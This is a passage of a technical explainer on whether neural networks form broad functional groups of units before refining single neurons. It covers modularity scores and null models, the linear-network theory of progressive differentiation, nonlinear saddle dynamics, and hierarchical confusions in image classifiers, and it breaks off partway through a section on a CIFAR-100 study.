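# Do neural networks learn coarse functional partitions before fine detail?

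## What it means for a network to divide its work before refining it

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many small, similar units, and it learns by adjusting all of them at once. The coarse-to-fine claim is that a network first divides its units into broad groups by function, forming a functional partition, and only later refines what single units do. The claim comes from *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023), in which Zhang, Zeng and colleagues trained two language models. They found that the functions of groups had largely settled after about 15% of training, and those of single units after about 75%.

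### Neurons, layers and training steps

A neuron in such a network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function, whose output is the neuron's activity. A common choice of function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and almost everything a network has learned is stored in its weights.

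Training begins from random weights. In each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the outputs are, and the training program shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Language models go through a great many steps in pre-training, where they learn to predict missing or upcoming tokens (words or pieces of words). Each step overwrites the previous weights, so the only record of a network's earlier weights is in checkpoints, which are copies that researchers save during training.

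The 2023 claim is about transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token by itself. The feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the weights, and most work on the functions of neurons looks there. Leaving out minor constants, such a layer computes

FFN(x) = σ(w₁·x) v₁ + σ(w₂·x) v₂ + … + σ(wₙ·x) vₙ

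Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token, wᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i, σ is the bending function, and vᵢ holds the neuron's outgoing weights. Each neuron compares x with the pattern in wᵢ and adds vᵢ to the output in proportion to the match. Geva and colleagues interpret the pattern as a key and vᵢ as its value in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). The number of neurons n is typically four times the length of x, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

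Because the layer is a plain sum, its neurons have no meaningful order, and none are neighbors in the way that brain cells are. The terms of the sum can also be grouped in any way. Twelve neurons can be sorted into three groups of four in 5,775 ways, all of which give the same output. Writing a layer as a sum of groups is therefore no evidence that the groups are real. A group should be called a module only if it does one job and depends little on the rest of the network.

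### Layers with groups built in

Some transformers have a division of work built into their architecture. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token through only a few of them. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the router multiplies the token's vector x by a table of learned weights to get one score per expert, keeps the k highest scores, and converts them into shares that add up to one. The layer's output is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, each multiplied by its share. With four experts, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k = 2, the first expert gets a share of 0.73, the second gets 0.27, and the other two are not used for that token.

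Real layers are bigger. The open model OLMoE has 64 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128. The larger model in DeepSeek's V4 series (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters (learned numbers such as weights), of which 49 billion are active for each token.

Each expert in a mixture-of-experts layer has its own neurons, so Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, write the layer as a sum over experts of sums over neurons. Researchers can therefore measure the same layer at two scales. An ordinary layer has no experts until someone clusters its neurons, usually after training, and the literature calls these groups experts too.

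A network can have stable expert assignments without having learned them. In the first few layers of the DeepSeek design, a fixed formula picks the experts from each token's ID number, so which expert handles which token is settled before the network has learned anything.

### Outputs, representations and the division of units

People who say that a network learns "coarse things first" may be referring to its outputs, the geometry of its representations, or the division of its units into groups. An image classifier's outputs, for example, may distinguish animals from vehicles before they distinguish dogs from cats. In its representations, the patterns of activity for animals may separate from those for vehicles before the patterns for dogs and cats separate from each other, a process usually called progressive differentiation. The coarse-to-fine claim is about the division of units. Evidence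 for the other two is much easier to find and can be mistaken for evidence of this division.

It should not count on its own, as a toy example shows. Two networks each have four linear hidden units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs. After training, the hidden units' activities are as follows.

| Input | Network A, units 1 to 4 | Network B, units 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 1, 0, 0 |
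| Cat | 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 2, −1, 0, 0 |
| Car | −0.5, −1.5, −0.5, −1.5 | −2, 0, 1, 0 |
| Truck | −1.5, −0.5, −1.5, −0.5 | −2, 0, −1, 0 |

Suppose that early in training network A gave 1, 1, 1, 1 for both animals and −1, −1, −1, −1 for both vehicles, while B gave 2, 0, 0, 0 and −2, 0, 0, 0. Both networks learned to separate animals from vehicles first. Their geometry also developed identically, with dog and cat ending up 2 apart and dog and car about 4.2 apart in each network. A final layer with suitable weights would produce the same outputs from either one.

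Ablation, which means switching off chosen units to see which abilities suffer, shows that the two networks divide their work differently. In B, removing unit 2 makes dogs and cats indistinguishable but does not impair the distinction between cars and trucks. In A, every unit contributes equally to every distinction. Removing unit 1 weakens the distinction between dogs and cats exactly as much as the one between cars and trucks, and there is no numerical basis for grouping unit 1 with unit 2 rather than unit 3. Network A went from coarse to fine in its outputs and its geometry without ever having a partition.

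Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, treat a module as a cluster of units in a layer that function alike. They draw the same distinction between looking for such clusters and asking whether two whole populations of neurons represent the inputs similarly.

### Modular in function, modular in wiring

The third sense covers two properties. Functional modularity is the degree to which different groups of units serve different functions, as judged from their activities or from interventions such as ablation. Structural modularity is the degree to which weights connect units more strongly within groups than between them. One might expect the two to be correlated, since units that work on separate problems need to exchange little information.

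Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested that expectation by fixing the networks' wiring themselves. Each network had two blocks of 100 neurons, with dense connections inside each block and an adjustable fraction of the possible connections between them. Each block received its own handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. The blocks needed to exchange only one bit, odd or even, so each could have specialised in its own digit.

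Béna and Goodman measured specialisation by retraining a small readout on each block, by searching for the weights that matter most for each digit, and by checking how far a block's activity depended on each digit. With about 18% of the possible cross-connections in place, the wiring was plainly modular, but the blocks showed little or no specialisation on any measure. Two of the measures began to rise only when fewer than 1 in 100 cross-connections remained. This shows that modular wiring doesn't guarantee modular function, though the network was small and the task artificial, and larger networks may behave differently.

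Functional modularity can also mean more than one thing. Lange and colleagues compared "upstream" measures, based on how similarly two units respond to the inputs, with "downstream" measures, based on how similarly they affect the output or the loss. Measures of the same kind usually agreed on how to group the units, but there was little agreement between the two kinds. A finding that groups settle early therefore depends on the measure used, and another measure might have produced different groups.

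### Two scores for a division

To study structural modularity, researchers represent the network as a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) make each neuron a node and each connection an edge, weighted by the connection's strength regardless of sign. In an ordinary layered network, edges run only between neighbouring layers, so the groups this method finds can span several layers. Experts sit within a single layer, so the two kinds of group describe different aspects of a network.

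The smallest useful example is two triangles joined by one edge: six nodes, seven edges, and an obvious division into two groups.

The simplest score for a division would be the total weight of the edges it cuts. Von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, explains why that fails: the cheapest cut often just snips a single node off the graph. The normalised cut repairs this by dividing each group's outgoing weight by the total weight touching the group, and then adding up over groups:

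normalised cut = Σ over groups (outgoing weight / total weight touching the group)

An edge inside a group touches it at both ends and so counts twice in the lower figure. Each triangle has three inner edges, which count six, and one outgoing edge, which counts one. The score is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7, or 0.286. Low is good. Splitting off one outer corner of a triangle instead gives 2/2 + 2/12, about 1.17, because everything that touches the lone node leaves its group. Filan and colleagues add a handy reading: divided by the number of groups, the score is the average share of a group's edge weight that crosses its border, here one seventh. (Some printed versions of the formula, von Luxburg's among them, carry a factor of one half, so scores from different papers may not be comparable as they stand.)

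The other standard score is Q, which Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced under the name "modularity". It takes the share of edge weight that lies within groups and subtracts the share that chance would put there:

Q = Σ over groups (share of edge weight inside the group − (share of edge ends in the group)²)

The squared term is the share of edges expected to fall within a group by chance. If a group holds half of all edge ends, joining the ends at random would put a quarter of the edges inside it. In the two triangles, six of the seven edges lie within groups and each group holds half the ends, so Q = 6/7 − (1/4 + 1/4) = 0.357. A higher Q means a better split. Putting all six nodes into one group scores exactly zero, and splitting off one outer corner scores slightly below zero.

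For g groups, Q cannot exceed 1 − 1/g. The maximum for two groups is therefore 0.5, so 0.357 is a fairly strong score. But Béna and Goodman's blocks showed little or no specialisation at almost the same score, 0.35.

*Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) reviews the "resolution limit" of Q. In a large enough graph, the division with the highest Q merges small groups that it would keep apart in a small graph. For example, in a graph made of four separate copies of the joined triangles, the division into eight triangles scores 0.732, while the division into four pairs scores 0.750. The pairs score higher even though the links within and between the triangles haven't changed. A researcher who finds a few broad groups by maximising Q may therefore be seeing a property of the score rather than of the network.

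### What chance can produce

Because Q subtracts a chance term, a blindly chosen division of a random graph scores about zero. But algorithms search an enormous number of divisions and report the best, so the reported score for a random graph can be higher. Newman and Girvan noted that their own algorithms always return some division, even of completely random networks.

People were surprised by how much modularity the search can find in a random graph. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (2004), Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral worked through a graph of 200 nodes in which every pair has a 2% chance of a link. Dividing the nodes at random into seven equal groups would leave about 8 links inside each group, while the best division typically has about 36. Their formula gives the best division a Q of roughly 0.49, which is higher than the Q of the two triangles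 and in the middle of the 0.3 to 0.7 range that Newman and Girvan gave as typical of networks with real communities. Q is this high because some parts of the graph are denser by chance, and the search finds them.

The size of this effect depends on how densely the graph is connected. McDiarmid and Skerman report that the best Q of a random graph shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the average number of links per node. So no fixed threshold for Q can separate real structure from chance, and a network's chance score will rise if it loses connections during training. Q therefore has to be compared with a null model, which uses randomisation to estimate the score expected by chance.

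A test of whether a network is modular should compare it with a null model made by randomising the network and running the same search for divisions on it. Keeping the network and randomising only the division is easier, but McDiarmid and Skerman point out that a random division of any fixed graph has a modularity score below zero on average, so practically any division found by a search algorithm will beat it. Filan and colleagues randomise the network by shuffling the weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes and destroys their arrangement. In one of their experiments, small image classifiers had an average normalised cut over twelve groups of 10.02 before pruning (the removal of weak connections) and 7.11 after it, where a lower cut means a more modular network. Shuffled versions of the pruned networks averaged 7.43, so most of the drop came from having fewer connections, and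 only 0.32 came from how those connections were arranged.

Freshly initialised networks also serve as a null model. Comparing a trained network with them can show that training changed the score, but not that the change came from how the weights are arranged.

### What an order in time would require

All this describes a network at one moment, but the coarse-to-fine claim is about the order in which structure develops. Measuring a finished network cannot establish that order, however modular the network is. Testing the claim requires many checkpoints from the same run, close enough together early in training to show groups forming.

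A partition should count as formed only if it resembles the final partition as well as those at neighbouring checkpoints. High similarity between neighbours shows that change is slow, but small changes can add up. If scores at neighbouring checkpoints correlate at 0.9, and each change is independent of the last, scores ten checkpoints apart correlate at about 0.35.

The two scales must also be measured equally well, which is harder because a group's score is an average and so varies less from noise than a single neuron's score. Suppose a neuron's score for some function is the sum of a part it shares with its group (variance 1), a part of its own (variance 4), and random jitter that differs between checkpoints (variance 5). Across two checkpoints, single neurons correlate at (1 + 4)/(1 + 4 + 5) = 0.5. Averaging over groups of 100 neurons divides the variance of the neurons' own parts and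 of the jitter by 100 but leaves the shared variance unchanged, so the groups correlate at 1.04/1.09, or about 0.95.

In this example, neither the groups nor the roles of single neurons have changed. If the jitter fades as training goes on, as one would expect when the steps get smaller, the groups will pass a correlation of 0.9 while the jitter is still about twenty times too large for single neurons to pass it. A plot over time would then seem to show groups settling early and neurons late, even though both were in place from the start. Randomly drawn groups do not expose the error, because they have no special shared part to preserve and their averages correlate at about 0.5, just as single neurons do. The error could affect the 2023 study, because Zhang and colleagues score each group by the mean of its neurons' scores.

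One remedy is to estimate the jitter from checkpoints only a few steps apart and check at each scale whether the change over longer stretches exceeds it. Another is to score each checkpoint twice, on separate halves of the test data, to find the highest correlation that the measure allows. Each scale needs its own test because results can differ between them. Zhou and colleagues report that neurons keep changing rank during pre-training, while the rankings of whole experts look comparatively stable.

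Finally, what a researcher can find depends on when they define the groups. For one of their two models, Zhang and colleagues clustered the neurons of the finished network and traced those clusters back through training. This method can show only how the final partition formed. If the network had an earlier, different partition that later dissolved, its groups would be scattered across the final ones and would look like disorder. It is safer to cluster every checkpoint afresh and compare the results, for instance by counting how many pairs of neurons share a group at both checkpoints and comparing that count with the number expected by chance. Built-in experts avoid the problem because the architecture fixes the groups before training starts, but then neurons can never change groups, and only what each group does can settle early.

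## Why broad distinctions are learned first in a solvable model

Psychologists saw neural networks learn broad distinctions first, long before anyone could explain why. For their book *Semantic Cognition* (2004), Rogers and McClelland trained a small nonlinear network to predict the properties of animals and plants, and tracked its hidden-layer activity during training. The patterns for animals and plants separated first, then those for birds and fish and for trees and flowers, and finally those for individual species. This order is called progressive differentiation, and children seem to learn categories in much the same order. A simulation alone could not show whether the network or the data produced it.

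In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) simplified a neural network until they could solve its training exactly. Their solution explains the order in which the network learns distinctions, but it leaves open how functions are divided among the neurons, which matters most for the coarse-to-fine claim.

### The network and its data

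The model is a linear network with one hidden layer. Its input x identifies an item. A first weight matrix W¹ turns x into the hidden activity W¹x, and a second matrix W² turns that into a list of predicted properties, W²W¹x. Training starts from small random weights and uses gradient descent to reduce the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual properties.

The product of two matrices is a matrix, so a network with a single weight matrix could compute everything this one can. The hidden layer only affects how the network learns.

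When the training steps are small, no single example has much effect, and learning depends on the table of correlations between inputs and outputs. Saxe and colleagues use a table with four items and seven properties.

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
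| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The singular value decomposition writes such a table as a sum of patterns called modes. Each mode has an item profile (one number per item), a property profile (one number per property), and a strength s, its singular value. The mode's contribution to a cell of the table is the product of s and the numbers for that cell's item and property. Modes are ordered from strongest to weakest, and the sum of the first few approximates the table at least as well as any other sum of that many patterns of this form.

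In this table, the strongest mode weights all four items equally and has a strength of √7, or about 2.65. The second mode, with a strength of √3, or about 1.73, separates animals from plants. Its entries are positive for canary and salmon and negative for oak and rose. Among the properties, moving has a positive entry and having roots has an equally large negative one. The entries for flying and swimming are positive and half as large, and those for bark and petals are negative and half as large. The remaining two modes each have a strength of 1. One separates canary from salmon, and the other separates oak from rose.

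### Why strong modes come first

If the starting weights are small and the inputs uncorrelated, the modes barely interfere with one another, so each can be followed separately. Let p be the strength with which the first weight matrix carries a mode and q the strength with which the second carries it. Their product a = pq is how much of the mode reaches the output, and training ought to bring a up to s. Gradient descent gives

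τ dp/dt = q(s − a) and τ dq/dt = p(s − a)

where τ is a unit of time set by the learning rate. The factor q appears in the first equation because a change in W¹ affects the error only as far as W² passes it on, and the same holds the other way round. Small random weights make p and q roughly equal, which reduces the two equations to one:

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

A mode therefore grows in proportion to what the network already has of it. The solution is

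a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

with a₀ the starting value. The curve is S-shaped: a long stretch near zero, a steep rise, and a plateau at s. Going from a small value ε to within ε of s takes approximately

t ≈ (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

The logarithm changes slowly, so the learning time is roughly inversely proportional to the mode's strength. With ε = 0.01 and constants absorbed into τ, the mode shared by all items takes about 2.1τ to learn, the split between animals and plants takes about 3.0τ, and the splits within each kind take about 4.6τ.

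A shallow network, which has one weight matrix and no hidden layer, instead follows τ db/dt = s − b, where b corresponds to a in the deep network. The gap between b and its final value s shrinks at the same exponential rate in every mode, regardless of the size of s. The next table shows the percentage of its final strength that each mode has reached, starting from a₀ = 0.01 in the deep network and from zero in the shallow one.

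| Time | Deep: all items | Deep: animal or plant | Deep: within each kind | Shallow: every mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1τ | 43 | 16 | 7 | 63 |
| 1.5τ | 91 | 51 | 17 | 78 |
| 2τ | 99 | 86 | 36 | 86 |
| 3τ | 100 | 99 | 80 | 95 |

The hidden layer therefore differentiates progressively, separating broad categories before the items within them. At 1.5τ, the patterns for canary and oak are 1.03 apart, while those for canary and salmon are 0.58 apart. By the end of training, the distances are 1.65 and 1.41, so most of the late change is between close relatives. The stages overlap less when the starting weights are smaller. When the animal–plant split is half complete, the splits within each kind are about 3% complete with a₀ = 0.0001, compared with 16% with a₀ = 0.01.

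As a side effect, the network partly predicts that salmon can fly halfway through training. The first two modes both raise that prediction, because some things fly and some of those are animals, and only the canary–salmon mode lowers it. In the example, the prediction rises to about 0.3 before falling to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare this error to the false beliefs that children sometimes hold, such as that worms have bones, and they prove that the shallow network's predictions never rise and then fall in this way.

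Adding a first hidden layer changes learning much more than adding further ones. In their *Supplementary Information*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli extend the solution to linear networks of any depth and find that extra layers slow training modestly, but the curves stay S-shaped.

### When the broad split is the stronger one

Nothing in the equations refers to breadth. The network learns strong modes first, and whether those are the broad ones depends on the data.

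For a regular hierarchy there is a simple rule for the squared strength of a split. Take any item, add up its similarity to every member of its own category, itself included, and subtract its total similarity to the members of the neighboring category. Similarity here is the number of shared properties. Suppose that each item has d properties and shares w of them with its kin and c with each stranger. For the split between animals and plants, the canary's own category contributes d + w and the two plants take away 2c. For the split within a kind, the canary contributes d and the salmon takes away w. The squared strengths are

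broad split: d + w − 2c

fine split: d − w

The broad split is stronger exactly when w is greater than c. In the example, d = 3, w = 2 and c = 1, which gives the earlier strengths of 3 and 1. The condition w > c is weak, since it only requires an item to have more in common with members of its own category than with other items, which is roughly what defines a category. That may be why the same broad-to-fine order appears in so many settings, including image classifiers.

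In a taller tree, the condition applies at every level. The network learns to tell animals from plants before birds from fish only if birds and fish are more alike than animals and plants are. Saxe and colleagues suggest that a similar effect could help explain why people learn names like "bird" before "animal" or "robin". They also analyze data from a simple model of evolution, in which each property starts as a random yes or no at the root of a tree and occasionally flips along a branch. In this model, finer levels are always weaker. Learning time grows roughly with the square root of the number of branches at a level, so if each branch splits in four and each level adds equally to the similarity, each level takes about twice as long to learn as the one above it.

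The data determine which distinctions are broad, though, and these need not match the ones a biologist would choose. Suppose we add two properties that only canary and rose share, such as bright color and strong contrast, and two that only salmon and oak share, so that every item has five properties. The squared strength of the animal–plant split is still 3, but that of the bright–dull split is 5, so the network learns the bright–dull split before the animal–plant split. A researcher who looked only for the animal–plant split would wrongly conclude that the network had skipped its coarse stage.

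### What can break the order

Item frequency also affects which distinctions are learned first, and it is the easiest factor to overlook. If canary and salmon appear three times as often as oak and rose, their columns in the correlation table triple, and the strength of the canary–salmon split rises from 1 to 3. The mode that carries most of what plants have in common has a strength of only about 2, so the network would learn to distinguish canaries from salmon before it had properly learned that oaks and roses have roots. Item frequencies in language data are far more uneven than this, so frequency is a serious rival explanation for any apparent coarse stage in a language model.

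The basic solution also assumes that the inputs for different items are equally dissimilar. When they aren't, the learning time of a mode scales as 1/(sλ), where λ is the variance of the input along that mode. Saxe and colleagues illustrate this with a network that must output how much wider than tall a rectangle is. The task becomes slow to learn when width and height tend to rise together, because the difference between them then hardly varies. By their formula, a correlation of 0.9 makes learning about 32 times slower than no correlation. A broad distinction can therefore be learned after a fine one if the input varies much less along the broad distinction.

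The solution also assumes that the starting weights are small and roughly balanced between layers. Saxe and colleagues trained two networks on the four items from small random weights and two from large ones. All four learned the same mapping. The networks that started small ended with nearly identical patterns of similarity between items in their hidden layers, while those that started large differed from each other, and the similarities in their hidden layers no longer matched those in their outputs. Larger starting weights do not remove the learning order all at once. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, find that at intermediate scales the plateaus shrink, but networks still move roughly from simpler to more complex solutions.

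The order of learning also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Muon, a recent optimizer used to train DeepSeek-V4, rescales each update so that all its directions have about equal size. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, study a simplified version on the linear network, building on a result they credit to Vasudeva and colleagues. In this version every mode grows at the same speed, and a mode of strength s is complete after a time proportional to √s, which reverses the order of completion. In the four-item example, the splits within each kind would finish at 1.00, the animal–plant split at 1.32 and the shared mode at 1.63, in the optimizer's own unit of time. Full Muon on a nonlinear network differed from ordinary gradient descent in the same way, but less strongly. When handwritten digits came with a telltale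 bright pixel, a network trained by gradient descent relied on the digit alone for much longer than one trained with Muon.

I would not stretch this to predictions about particular large models, since real training adds a great deal that the simplified version lacks.

### The rotation that the solution leaves open

All of this concerns modes, and a mode is not a neuron. The full solution for the two weight matrices is

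W¹ = R √A Vᵀ and W² = U √A Rᵀ

where V holds the item profiles, U the property profiles, and A the current strengths of the modes. R is a rotation of the hidden layer: it turns the axes and keeps all lengths and angles. When the two matrices are multiplied, R cancels. Any rotation gives the same outputs, the same distances between hidden patterns and the same learning curves.

Each neuron is one axis of the hidden layer, so R determines what each neuron does. Networks A and B in the earlier example of dogs, cats, cars and trucks differ by such a rotation. B's rotation gives each split its own neuron, while A's, like almost any other choice of R, spreads every split over all the neurons.

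The random starting weights determine R, and ordinary random weights favor no axis over any other, so modes would be neatly assigned to neurons only by chance. As expected, Saxe and colleagues found that single neurons responded to mixtures of items, and that the mixtures differed from one trained network to the next. In a hidden layer of 16 neurons, removing one would weaken each distinction by a sixteenth on average. Layers do not specialize either, since Saxe and colleagues show that every layer of a deeper linear network represents all the distinctions, broad and fine.

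The theory therefore predicts progressive differentiation without a functional partition. Neurons' preferences for animals or plants vary continuously, with no gap separating two groups, and removing all the animal-preferring neurons would on average damage the network's knowledge of plants as much as its knowledge of animals. A researcher could still mistake progressive differentiation for coarse groups forming first and single neurons specializing afterwards. If each neuron is labeled by whether it responds more to animals or to plants, the labels settle as soon as the network learns the broad split, while labels for the item each neuron responds to most settle later.

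Something similar may hold for language. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* applies the same decomposition to the statistics of which words follow which contexts.

 

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that concepts with larger singular values are learned faster, and that categories people can recognize, such as kinds of words, correspond to combinations of positive and negative values on several top concepts. A recognizable category therefore need not lie along a single direction, let alone correspond to a single neuron.

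### Whether nonlinear networks remove the freedom

A nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the hidden layer generally changes the output. This gives real networks a possible route to specialized neurons that the linear model lacks. Several analyses from 2025 and 2026 examine how this affects learning. Most study saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in which training lingers near a series of saddles. A saddle is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall in some direction. The loss plateaus near each one.

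Zhang, Saxe and Latham identify two routes from one plateau to the next. If a neuron's response is linear in its incoming weights, the data determine the order in which directions are learned, and all neurons turn together toward the strongest mode, then toward the next. If the response is quadratic, differences in the starting weights make the neurons grow one at a time, and the rotation freedom is lost. The simplest equation for this quadratic case is dv/dt = v², under which a neuron's strength v grows faster the larger it already is. If two neurons start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second has reached only about 0.08 when the first reaches 1. Under linear growth, it would have reached 0.9.

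This route gives single neurons distinct roles, but it makes the stages of learning depend less on hierarchy in the data. When Zhang, Saxe and Latham made all the modes equally strong, the plateaus between stages disappeared in the linear network. In a simplified attention model that follows the quadratic route, the plateaus became shorter but remained. A staged loss curve in such a model therefore does not show that the data have broad and fine levels.

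In the linear network, symmetry entangles the hidden neurons, so *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) tracks abstract directions instead of individual neurons. The paper also studies a network with squared activations that learns modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. In one run, the clock had 20 positions, and the network encoded each number as a shifted copy of a signal made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. Its 18 hidden neurons formed groups by frequency, and the network learned the strongest wave first.

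The neurons do divide the labor, with groups forming one after another in order of importance. Each group is tuned to a single frequency from the start, while the remaining neurons stay dormant. The coarse-to-fine claim describes broad groups that later split into finer ones, which doesn't happen here. The experiment could hardly have shown such a split, because there is no hierarchy among the three frequencies.

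Results for ReLU networks, whose activation function turns negative totals into zero, are less complete. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) review earlier work showing that groups of neurons in shallow networks end up with the same activity up to scaling. For deep networks, they prove that the best direction for leaving the first saddle is dominated by one mode in the deeper layers. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value is at least ℓ^(1/4) times every other, a factor of 2 at layer 16. This result concerns the first step of training and points to shared activity more than to separate groups.

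The staged order may not carry over to every nonlinear network. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, study deep networks with smooth activations and a single output. When the target contains several features, the network leaves the first saddle with all of them growing together, in proportions that the target and inputs fix in advance. This is limited evidence against the linear theory, because a linear network with one output has only one mode to learn. Tanh networks are a clearer exception. Zhang, Saxe and Latham expect them to start like linear networks, since tanh is nearly linear around zero, but not to keep moving from saddle to saddle.

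Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of this question on hierarchical data in *Make Haste Slowly*. They gave a ReLU network items like those of Saxe and colleagues, plus a signal for one of three contexts. Some properties of an item held in every context and others in only one. They showed that the network learns exactly as a set of linear pathways would, each switched on for certain inputs. Four pathways accounted for its training. Because each pathway is linear, the theory again describes directions within it, not individual neurons.

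The pathways divide the network, but they depend on each other too much to be modules. Each context-specific pathway was active in two contexts rather than just one, and produced properties belonging to all three, including wrong ones that the other pathways learned to cancel. Removing one pathway would therefore leave the others' errors uncorrected. Sharing neurons in this way lowered the loss fastest, and the tendency to share grew with more contexts and more hidden layers.

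## How image classifiers separate groups of classes before single classes

Image classifiers are useful for testing the broad-to-fine order outside the linear theory because they are nonlinear, learn from photographs, and make mistakes that are easy to sort. A classifier that mistakes a beagle for a terrier has the broad group right but the single class wrong, while one that mistakes it for a truck has both wrong. Several studies find that mistakes between broad groups become rare before mistakes within them. But these studies all measure outputs or representations, and none sorts a layer's neurons into groups and follows those groups through training.

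The labels in these studies usually contain no hierarchy. Each class has its own output, and the loss penalizes mistaking a beagle for a terrier as heavily as mistaking it for a truck with the same confidence. If a network still learns to separate dogs from trucks before it separates breeds, it probably does so because images of dogs look more like each other than like images of trucks.

### Mistakes that stay within broad groups

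In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) examined publicly available convolutional networks trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Such networks slide small pattern detectors across an image. For each network, the researchers built a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network mistakes one class for another, and reordered its rows and columns to put similar classes side by side. More than 98% of the mistakes then fell within two blocks, one of natural objects such as plants and animals, and the other of artifacts such as vehicles and devices. If the mistakes were random, only about half would fall within two blocks of equal size.

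The same blocks appear when the classes are listed in the order of WordNet, the dictionary hierarchy from which ImageNet takes its categories. This supports the blocks independently of the search, which would have found some blocks in any case. None of the networks had used the WordNet hierarchy in training.

Alsallakh and colleagues trained AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and drew its confusion matrix after successive epochs (passes through the training images). At the start, the mistakes were spread evenly. The two large blocks were visible after one epoch, and subgroups appeared within them during the second. By the end, most remaining mistakes were between classes in the same narrow group.

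This is good evidence of a broad-to-fine order in the outputs. It doesn't show what happened before the first matrix, which came after a full epoch of 1.2 million images and thousands of training steps. It also can't show whether a network has a functional partition, because networks A and B in the earlier example of dogs, cats, cars and trucks could produce the same sequence of matrices.

### Early layers and early epochs

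Alsallakh and colleagues also recorded each neuron's average response to each class and tracked how these profiles changed during training. The profiles settled within the first two epochs in the early layers but took longer in deeper layers. As training continued, changes were increasingly confined to the last layers. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on each layer's activity to find out which groups a weighted sum of that activity could already separate. Early layers separated the broad groups almost as well as the output layer did, but separating narrow groups required deeper layers.

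The comparison is between layers rather than between groups of neurons and their members, so it doesn't show that coarse modules form before fine ones. A network's early layers can settle quickly and its deep layers slowly without any neuron going from a broad function to a narrow one.

The closest that the study comes to groups of neurons is an analysis of GoogLeNet, a deeper network, after training. It scores how well a neuron singles out a group of classes:

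score = lower quartile of its responses to the group / upper quartile of its responses to everything else

A score above 1 means that three quarters of the group's images excite the neuron more than three quarters of the other images do. In one of the deeper layers, the best-scoring neurons could separate wheeled vehicles from other classes, which no neuron in an early layer could do. But some neurons that responded to vehicles responded just as readily to mammals, apparently because they detected a pose the two share. No neuron stood out for devices. If these neurons form groups, the groups don't simply follow the categories in the confusion matrix.

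A single class can be easy to distinguish if its images are simple. GoogLeNet was less accurate than the shallower AlexNet on a few classes made of simple shapes, such as ping-pong balls and horizontal bars, and a classifier that used GoogLeNet's intermediate layers did better on these classes than GoogLeNet's output layer did.

Alsallakh and colleagues then built the hierarchy into training. They attached side branches to AlexNet's convolutional layers and trained each branch to predict groups of classes, with three broad groups at the first layer and more groups at later layers. They removed the branches after training, so the final network was no larger than the original.

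| Network | Best guess wrong | Right class not in best five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AlexNet | 42.6% | 19.6% |
| AlexNet trained with group branches | 34.3% | 13.0% |

The paper credits the whole improvement to the hierarchy, which goes too far because the branches also gave the early layers a direct error signal. That signal could help regardless of what the branches predict. A fair control would use the same branches with randomly chosen groups.

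Work on other training methods suggests that what a layer learns can depend on its training targets. *HCL-FF* (2026) uses the forward-forward algorithm, which trains each layer on its own objective instead of passing errors back from the output. When shallow layers were given broad targets and deeper layers finer ones, the shallow layers became good at separating broad groups and poor at separating single classes. Two rival methods trained every layer on the full classification. Their shallow layers did worse on the broad groups but could do better on single classes. Depth alone therefore doesn't force a network to learn broad groups in its early layers and single classes in its later ones.

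### A closer look at the first epoch

Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026), in *The Confusion is Real*, followed confusions in more detail. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes grouped into 20 superclasses. They trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, for 71 epochs, and every five epochs they fitted linear classifiers to the activity at four depths. Some classifiers learned to predict the true labels, which shows what information the representation makes available, while others learned to predict the network's own answers, which shows how the network used that information.

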